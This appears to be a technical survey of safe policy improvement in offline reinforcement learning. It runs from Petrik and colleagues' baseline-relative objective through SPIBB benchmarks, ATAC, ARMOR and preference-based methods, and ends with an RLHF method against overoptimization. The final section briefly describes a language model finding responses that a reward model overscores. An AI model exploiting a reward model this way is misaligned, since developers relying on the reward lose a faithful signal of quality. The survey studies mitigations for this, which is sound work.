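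Knowing the battery's physics greatly reduces the data requirement. If the observed price changes are spread evenly over ten price levels, the error bound at δ = 0.05 is about 0.49 with 1,000 observations and about 0.21 with 5,500. The paper's experiment uses roughly 1,000 to 5,500 observations, so the error formula is far more informative here than in the grid. The loss bound of Theorem 5 is still useless because the discount factor is 0.9999, which means the bound would fall below the largest possible loss only after about 10 billion observations of each price level.

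Petrik and colleagues report that Algorithm 1 performed best "in most cases", compared with the plain model and the accept-or-reject algorithm. The size of the advantage is unclear because the text doesn't explain the plot's vertical scale, which runs from −0.20 to 0.15 and is labeled in percent. If the label is right, no method gained more than 0.15% over the baseline, which would hardly matter. The numbers may instead be fractions that were not converted to percentages, in which case the scale runs from −20% to 15%, closer to the grid's.

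The curves average only five runs. A method that does worse than the baseline 20% of the time would still have about a 33% chance of doing at least as well as the baseline in all five.

The operator's trades don't affect the price, so comparing two policies under the same model should help most in this kind of problem. But Algorithm 1 ignores the price uncertainty only for the baseline's actions, so its success is evidence that a cautious preference for the baseline works, and only indirect evidence for the exact objective.

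As in the grid, the data give no more information about the baseline's actions than about others, because each recorded price change is equally informative about all trades at that price.

### The missing comparison

When data are scarce, the accept-or-reject algorithm nearly always returns the baseline, which makes it a weak point of comparison. Comparing Algorithm 1 with the plain robust method, which maximizes worst-case return and uses the result without any test, would be more informative. The two differ only in that Algorithm 1 sets the baseline's errors to zero, so the gap between their results would measure what that step contributes.

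The final paper reports in one sentence that, in the energy problem, a robust MDP with no baseline performed about as well as the plain model. It shows no curve for this result and gives no corresponding result for the grid. The sentence is absent from the July preprint, so it may be a reply to the NIPS reviewer who asked why Algorithm 1 should beat the plain robust method. The result suggests that the advantage in the energy problem came from the preference for the baseline, not from robustness alone.

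### Later benchmarks left Algorithm 1 out

Three later papers tested some of the 2016 methods against SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, but none of them tested Algorithm 1.

| Benchmark | Algorithm 1 | Plain robust method | Reward-adjusted method | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues | No | Yes, except on the helicopter | Yes | Small grid, random MDPs, helicopter |
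| Nadjahi and colleagues | No | Yes, except on the helicopter | Yes | Random MDPs, helicopter |
| Simão and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Random MDPs, helicopter |

The plain model's results may still indicate how Algorithm 1 would perform, because the two methods coincide if the algorithm is extended to randomized baselines like those of Laroche and colleagues. The extended algorithm would have performed well on average and very poorly in the worst runs, though the 2016 paper didn't propose this extension.

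More recent work also starts from SPIBB. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) presents SPIBB as a way to improve on the policy that produced the data. *Deep SPI* (2025), which concerns systems that also learn how to represent states, calls it intractable to find a policy that improves on the baseline in every admissible model.

### Small grids and random problems

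Laroche and colleagues used a 25-state grid in which a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time and the only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner. The baseline earns 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. The datasets contain between 10 and 10,000 trajectories, each recording one complete episode. They generated 100,000 datasets of each size and reported both the average return and the average over the worst 1% of runs.

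The plain robust method did worse than the plain model on average, and its worst 1% of runs were too poor to fit on the chart. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. This may be partly because Laroche and colleagues' uncertainty set allows errors in the rewards as well as the transitions, so a state near the goal with little data can have a negative reward in the worst case. The 2016 paper treats the rewards as known. Under that assumption, because the grid has no negative rewards, a robust policy would have gained nothing by avoiding the goal.

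Both 2016 methods also come with a safety test, which failed every time. The robust method with its test returned the baseline for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 trajectories. Laroche and colleagues therefore reported results for both methods without the tests, which removes the methods' guarantees.

Laroche and colleagues also changed the penalty in the reward-adjusted method. In theory, the method should subtract about 100/√N from the reward of a state-action pair with N observations. For a pair with 100 observations, that is a penalty of 10 in a problem where no policy can earn more than 1. They replaced the 100 with an adjustable number and found that 0.003 worked best, which makes the penalty about 33,000 times smaller. At 0.002 or less the method behaved like the plain model, and at 0.004 or more it avoided the goal.

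With its penalty coefficient set to 0.003, the reward-adjusted method had the best average returns on the grid, along with the SPIBB variant that has no guarantee. SPIBB was close behind. But with small datasets, the reward-adjusted method's worst 1% of runs included some disastrous policies, while the SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline. The 2016 safety theorem doesn't rule out these failures because it applies only with the full penalty and the test.

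Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with data from a uniformly random policy, as in the 2016 grid. The plain model was safe even in its worst 1% of runs once it had 100 trajectories. With data from the baseline, it had produced disastrous policies even on some very large datasets, because the baseline took certain actions so rarely that the model's estimates for them were based on one or two observations. Data from a random policy therefore make the plain model look safer than it would be in ordinary use. With data from the baseline, Algorithm 1's lead over the plain model in 2016 might have been larger, or both might have done worse.

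The random MDPs have 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each action. The baselines range from barely better than random behavior to nearly optimal, which changes the ranking:

- With a poor baseline, the plain model and the reward-adjusted method did best, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets.
- With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal, the average returns were close together, but only SPIBB and its variant had acceptable worst runs.

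"Acceptable" allows for some loss. Laroche and colleagues still count a shortfall as good if it is half the distance between the baseline and the optimal policy. With the strong baseline, that shortfall is 5% of the distance between random and optimal behavior.

Nadjahi and colleagues found similar results with strong baselines. The plain model and the reward-adjusted method had the highest average performance but were unsafe in their worst 1% of runs. The plain robust method did so poorly that Nadjahi and colleagues don't discuss it further. Simão and colleagues confirmed the pattern for the plain model and the reward-adjusted method, using 10 to 2,000 trajectories and 250,000 repetitions.

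### The helicopter

The helicopter problem has too many states to count, since position and velocity vary continuously. The methods use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and instead of counting identical past situations, they measure how many similar ones the data contain. The helicopter's goal is to leave a square area as close as possible to one corner, which earns a reward of up to 10. Flying too fast ends the run with a reward of −1.

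Simão and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 datasets of each size. In the table, "1% level" is the return that 99% of the trained policies exceeded, and "better" is the share of policies that beat the baseline's average. The last row uses a baseline that a neural network estimated from the data.

| Method | Mean, 3,000 transitions | 1% level | Better | Mean, 10,000 transitions | 1% level | Better |
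|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | – | 2.27 | 2.18 | – |
| Neural network alone | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.1% | 0.25 | −1.00 | 7.6% |
| Reward-adjusted | 0.37 | −0.99 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 | 87.6% |
| SPIBB | 2.85 | 1.90 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 2.39 | 99.2% |
| Soft SPIBB | 2.99 | 2.31 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 | 100% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 1.43 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 2.15 | 97.3% |

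With 10,000 transitions, the reward-adjusted method's average is well above the baseline's, but about one policy in eight is worse than the baseline, and the worst are far worse. With 3,000 transitions, the method almost always produces a policy worse than the baseline. The fairest comparison is with SPIBB using an estimated baseline (last row), because the reward-adjusted method doesn't need to know the baseline either. That version of SPIBB has a lower average on the larger datasets but a much better 1% level.

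These results also depend heavily on tuning. Laroche and colleagues tried penalty settings up to 0.1 on the helicopter and found that the reward-adjusted method performed far below the baseline with 10,000 transitions. Simão and colleagues used a setting of 1 for datasets of that size. On the grid, where returns are much smaller, the best setting was 0.003. An organization with only a fixed dataset can't run hundreds of trials in the real environment to find the right value, so its results could easily be worse than the benchmark results.

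## The same objective with learned models and learned rewards

Most of the methods so far need a list of states, at least to count visits to them. Most robots, like the helicopter, have no such list, and neither does a language model, which can receive any text. Here researchers replace the table of transition probabilities with learned functions, usually neural networks. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) apply the max-min difference in this setting in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They call it relative pessimism, as opposed to absolute pessimism, which maximizes worst-case return. They don't cite the 2016 paper by Petrik and colleagues. They wanted a method that stays safe whatever degree of caution its user sets.

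### A value function as the opponent

In their algorithm, ATAC, nature picks a value function f instead of transition probabilities. The number f(s,a) stands for what a policy π earns by taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and f(s,π) is the average of f(s,a) over π's actions. The true value function satisfies

ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) = 1/(1 − γ) · average of [ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ],

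where the average covers the states and actions that the baseline encounters, with less weight on later ones. The argument resembles the proof of Theorem 5, but it switches policies instead of models. If the shop follows the baseline up to some week and π from then on, postponing the switch by one week costs f(s,π) − f(s,a), and these costs add up to the whole difference. The baseline's own records supply the states and actions, and only f is missing.

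Let L(π,f) be the average in the formula. Let B(π,f) be the average squared gap between f(s,a) and the reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the true value function, B is zero. Nature minimizes

L(π, f) + β · B(π, f),

and the algorithm looks for the policy with the largest L after nature has chosen. The user sets β. A large β forces nature to respect the recorded rewards, while at β = 0 it can ignore them.

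For example, suppose the shop makes one decision per customer, and its baseline emails 80% of them and offers the other 20% a discount. Emails have earned 0.5 on average and discounts 0.7. If a new policy offers more discounts, nature lowers the value of a discount and raises the value of an email. Distorting the discount's value is cheaper because there are fewer records of it. Solving this small game gives:

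| β | Share of customers who get a discount | True gain per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.006 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.064 |
| 25 or more | 100% | 0.16 |

If the baseline had never offered discounts, nature could set their value to zero without penalty, and the shop would keep the baseline for any β.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting policy is never worse than the baseline for any β. The proof assumes that the baseline is one of the candidate policies and that the candidate functions include the true value function of every candidate policy. Nature can always pick π's true value function, for which B is zero, so L never overstates π's true advantage. For the baseline, L is zero for every f. With N records, the policy may fall short of the baseline by an error that shrinks as N grows, provided β grows more slowly than N.

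The subtraction matters only because nature can contradict the records by accepting a penalty. If B had to be exactly zero, L would equal (1 − γ) times the difference between the value f gives π at the start and the baseline's return. That return is a constant known from the records, so subtracting it wouldn't change the best policy, as in Proposition 7. By contrast, at β = 0, absolute pessimism gives every policy the lowest possible value, so it provides no way to choose between them, while relative pessimism imitates the baseline.

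### Training ATAC

ATAC starts by imitating the recorded actions. It then repeats three steps, each time with 256 records drawn at random:

1. Adjust two value networks slightly to reduce L + βB.
2. Adjust the policy slightly toward actions that the first value network rates more highly.
3. Update slow-moving copies of the value networks, which help to keep the estimates of B stable.

The step size for the policy is a thousand times smaller than for the value networks, so nature can come close to its best response before the policy moves again.

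ATAC penalizes B instead of imposing a hard limit on it, which is easier to optimize but uses data less efficiently. In the bound on how far ATAC falls short of the best policy that the data cover, the error shrinks as 1/N^(1/3), whereas with a hard limit it would shrink as 1/√N. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much.

The implementation also departs from the theorems, which cover a random mixture of all the policies that training produces and assume an optimizer whose average shortfall goes to zero. Cheng and colleagues know of a provably efficient optimizer of this kind only when the value functions are linear in fixed features and the policies belong to a particular family. In practice, they use ordinary gradient steps and keep either the last policy or the best of nine saved ones.

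They also choose β separately for each dataset by trying the resulting policies in the simulator. They defend this by arguing that a policy close to the baseline is fairly safe to try, so a user can start at β = 0 and raise it until performance drops. But a hospital with only its records couldn't tune β this way.

The tests used D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table shows some of the 2022 results, each the median score of the last policy from ten runs. CQL is a widely used pessimistic method.

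| Robot and source of the data | Policy behind the data | ATAC | Same method with absolute pessimism | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, recordings made during training | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 86.6 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert policies | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.0 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 62.4 |
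| Half-cheetah, random policy | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 35.4 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 |

The fourth column shows results for a version that differs from ATAC mainly in leaving out the baseline, a comparison the 2016 experiments lacked. On the two datasets that include expert data, this version performed worse than the policy that generated the data, while ATAC performed much better than that policy. Subtracting the baseline didn't always help, as the second row shows.

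The safety property clearly fails in the last row. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depend on what happened earlier, so no policy without memory can reproduce them. If so, the baseline is not among the candidate policies, and the theorem doesn't apply.

### A learned model as the opponent

ATAC's guarantee covers only the policy that produced the data. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by letting nature pick a complete model again. Its method, ARMOR, maximizes the guaranteed improvement exactly as in the 2016 paper, but π_B can be any policy the user can query, and Ξ is a set of neural networks that predict next states and rewards.

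A network belongs to Ξ if its misfit is within α of the best network's. The misfit is a sum over all records of how improbable each transition is under the network and how far the predicted reward is from the recorded one. Because the misfit is a sum, a fixed α excludes more networks as data accumulate. If a network's misfit exceeds the best network's by an average of 0.01 per record, the total difference is 1 after 100 records and 100 after 10,000.

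The policy is at least as good as the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ if α is at least a constant times log(M/δ), where M is the number of candidate networks. The candidate networks must include the true model, and the candidate policies must include the baseline. The proof is the short one given for π_S. *ARMOR* (2022), an earlier paper on the same method, notes that this guarantee doesn't have the sampling error of order 1/√N that ATAC's has. ATAC compares a policy with recorded actions, so even the baseline can appear to differ from itself by chance. ARMOR computes both returns in the same model, so the baseline's advantage over itself is exactly zero.

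Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with a row of five cells. The robot starts in the middle, and reaching the left end earns 0.1 while reaching the right end earns 1. The data come from a policy that always goes left, but the baseline always goes right. Under absolute pessimism, the robot goes left, because the data contain no evidence that going right earns anything. Under relative pessimism, it goes right, because going left would put it 0.9 behind the baseline (ignoring discounting) in the worst case, a model in which the baseline reaches the right end. Where there are no data, a policy can be sure of keeping up with the baseline only by copying it.

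This protects a baseline that the data don't cover, whether the baseline is good or bad. If going right led to a cliff, ARMOR would still go right unless the data ruled out every model in which going right was better.

### What gradient steps do to the guarantee

For a fixed π, nature's problem in ARMOR is policy comparison, which is coNP-hard even when the states are listed explicitly and the uncertainty is independent. ARMOR replaces the limit α with a penalty for misfit and searches using gradient steps.

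ARMOR first fits one network, the model, to the data. In each later round, the model predicts what follows a sample of states and actions. Nature then adjusts the model and two value networks to make π look worse than the baseline. One penalty keeps the value networks consistent with the model, and another keeps the model consistent with the data. ARMOR then updates π with a much smaller step, to make it look better relative to the baseline. Finally, ARMOR simulates both π and the baseline in the current model and adds the states they reach to the pool sampled in later rounds, so nature's adjustments also account for states that only the baseline would visit.

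If the policy steps stop early, the shop may miss a better policy, but any policy with a guaranteed improvement of zero or more is still safe. If nature's steps stop early, the computed improvement is too high and the policy may be worse than the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak. Training doesn't produce an error bound, so a user can't tell whether this has happened.

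The 2023 experiments only partly support the method. In the first set, the baseline was a policy trained to imitate the one that collected the data. ARMOR was competitive with the best methods of the time on most D4RL datasets. For example, it scored 101.4 on the medium-quality Hopper data, compared with 85.6 for ATAC. But on the medium-quality Half-cheetah data, it scored 54.2, while RAMBO, a similar method without a baseline, scored 77.6.

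The second set of experiments tested the new guarantee on 14 datasets, with a near-expert baseline that takes actions outside the data. ARMOR was "no worse" than the baseline on all 14 and clearly better on five. But "no worse" meant only that the confidence intervals overlapped, which happens easily with few runs. The learned policy was also built by adding a correction to the baseline's action, which makes it easy to stay near the baseline even if nature is a weak adversary.

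Another result suggests that nature's choice of model contributed little. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a version in which the model is trained only to fit the data, not to harm the policy. It scored 100.4, 91.0 and 56.3 on the three mediocre datasets, against 101.4, 90.7 and 54.2 for the full method, though its results varied more between runs. They conjecture that the value networks, which are still trained against the policy, provide most of the protection. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well gradient steps find the worst model.

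### Baselines that nothing can improve on

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that, for any uncertainty set Ξ, if a baseline is optimal in at least one model in Ξ, no policy has a positive guaranteed improvement over it, because no policy can beat it in that model. The actuator setting c = 0 was an example, since it is the best setting when p = 0.

The same is true of the policy with the highest worst-case return. No policy can beat it in every model, because that policy would then have a higher worst-case return. Similar arguments apply to the policy with the smallest regret against the best policy and to π_S itself. Running the method again with π_S as the baseline therefore gains nothing unless new data have made Ξ smaller.

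The order of the shop's decisions therefore matters. Suppose it switches to the policy optimal for the estimate P̂ and only then looks for guaranteed improvements. It won't find any, because P̂ belongs to Ξ, even if the switch made things worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the baseline defines the method's objective and so is more than a setting to tune.

### Why preference data require the subtraction

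The main uncertainty so far has been about what happens after each action, but when companies train language models on human preferences, it is about which responses are good. People compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and companies then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

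The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response 1 to response 0 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[ r(1) − r(0) ])),

where r is the reward. A difference of 1 corresponds to a preference of 73%. Rewards of 1 and 0 give this percentage, and so do rewards of 9 and 8. Adding the same number to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so no amount of data can reveal the level of the rewards.

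This makes worst-case return nearly meaningless. Suppose people prefer concise answers to long ones 73% of the time, the current model (the baseline) always gives long ones, and rewards can lie anywhere between −10 and 10. The concise policy has a worst-case return of −9, which reflects the assumed range rather than the data. The separate-bounds test also fails, because −9 is below the baseline's best case of 9. Yet the concise policy is better by 1 under every reward function that fits the data. The unknown reward level has the same effect as the ±10 outcome in the 2016 example, except that here it is always present.

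Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore subtract the baseline's reward under the same reward function. With the rules of the environment known, they

maximize over π the minimum over r in Ξ of [ ρ(π, r) − ρ(π_B, r) ],

where Ξ now contains the reward functions that explain the recorded preferences almost as well as the best one does. They call the resemblance to ATAC superficial, since Cheng and colleagues subtract the baseline to gain robustness, while here the data leave no choice. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts the same objective and gives the same reason for the subtraction.

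### Why uncertain rewards are easier

If the transitions are known, each policy produces each possible history h with a known probability, which doesn't depend on r. The difference is then

ρ(π, r) − ρ(π_B, r) = Σ over h of [ P_π(h) − P_B(h) ] · r(h),

which is linear in the rewards that nature chooses. Uncertain transitions multiply along a path, but uncertain rewards only add up, as in a one-step decision.

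For a problem of the shop's kind, with a separate reward for each state and action, this makes an exact solution possible. If y(s,a) is the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, the shop can

maximize over y the minimum over r in Ξ of Σ [ y(s,a) − y_B(s,a) ] · r(s,a).

When linear inequalities describe Ξ, this is a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time however long the process runs. By contrast, Xu and Mannor proved that minimizing regret against the best policy is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain. The problems differ because their comparison policy changes with r, while y_B is fixed.

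Zhan and colleagues nevertheless describe their optimization step as computationally hard in general. They allow the reward to depend on the whole history, and even a problem with ten states, four actions and 12 steps has about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ histories, too many to list. If a neural network represents the reward, Ξ may also have an irregular shape.

They suggest the same remedy as in ARMOR: replace the limit on misfit with a penalty and alternate gradient steps. In each round, nature lowers the reward of a history that π produced, raises the reward of one that the baseline produced, and adjusts the reward function to better fit the recorded preferences. The policy then moves toward histories with higher rewards.

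Their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the preference model is right, the rewards are bounded, and Ξ comes from a class of functions that includes the true reward. The shortfall against any target policy is at most proportional to

C · κ · √( log(K/δ) / N ),

where N is the number of comparisons and K measures the size of the class. C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the difference between the target and the baseline. If the target is the baseline, C is zero, so the new policy is at least as good.

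The factor κ reflects how little a lopsided preference reveals about the size of the reward difference. If people choose one response 99.9% of the time, a slightly larger difference barely changes their answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5 if rewards range from 0 to 1, about 150 if they range up to 5, and about 22,000 if they range up to 10. The number of comparisons needed grows with κ².

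Zhan and colleagues extend the method to unknown transitions, but in that setting they apply the same-model comparison only to rewards. Nature's choice of transitions affects π's return, while the baseline's return is computed from a fixed distribution of histories. This approach resembles Proposition 7 and is reasonable if the recorded histories came from the baseline. However, the bound then contains a second term for errors in the transitions. This term doesn't vanish when the target is the baseline, so the exact safety guarantee no longer holds.

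### An opponent that cancels out

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) applies the objective to language models and removes the inner problem. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and overoptimization is the tendency of a model to find responses that the reward model scores too highly.

A response to a prompt x is a single decision, so there are no transitions. Let π₀ be the language model before this training, and let D(r) be the misfit of a reward function r to the recorded preferences. Liu and colleagues

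maximize over π the minimum over r of { η · [ ρ(π, r) − ρ(π_B, r) − τ · KL(π, π₀) ] + D(r) }.

The KL term measures how far π has moved from π₀, and η and τ are weights. The baseline π_B need not be π₀.

If the set of reward functions is convex, or close enough to it, nature can choose first without changing the result. For a fixed r, the best policy then has a known formula,

π(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp( r(x,a)/τ ) / Z(x),

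where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is τ · log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,a) = τ · log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) + τ · log Z(x).

Subtracting the reward of a baseline response b from τ · log Z(x) leaves −τ · log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ). Z(x) cancels only because the objective subtracts the baseline.

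This leaves a single minimization over π of two terms. One is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other is −ητ · log π(b|x), which trains the model to imitate the baseline's responses. Other researchers had already added such an imitation term to preference training, and Liu and colleagues explain it as the effect of an opponent who chooses the reward function.

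An example with three responses, a, b and c, whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, shows the benefit of the imitation term. The data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred a to b. The original model gives the responses with probabilities 45%, 45% and 10%, for an average reward of 0.675. DPO only makes b unlikely relative to a, so one of its solutions gives a and c half the time each, which lowers the average reward to 0.5. If the baseline always gives a, the imitation term rules this solution out, and the model learns to give a every time.

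In the experiments, the baseline is the set of responses that people or other models preferred in the training data, not a policy in use. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than that of Zhan and colleagues. Because the objective penalizes misfit instead of limiting it, an error term remains even when the target is the baseline. If rewards range from 0 to 5, that term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until there are at least 7.5 million comparisons. One experiment used a dataset with about 60,000 prompts. The proof that the maximization and minimization can be swapped also needs a convexity condition that neural networks generally don't meet.

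The experiments used the new method to train two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. GPT-4 compared their answers to 150 test prompts with those of the same models trained by DPO alone. The new method won 56% of the comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 prompts, chance alone produces deviations of about four percentage points, so neither result is convincing on its own. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the average rose from 7.28 to 7.38 for one model and from 7.69 to 7.92 for the other.

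Training with the imitation term kept the preferred responses more probable than DPO did, as the theory predicts. But the imitation term directly rewards those responses, so it would have this effect even if the argument about an opponent were wrong.
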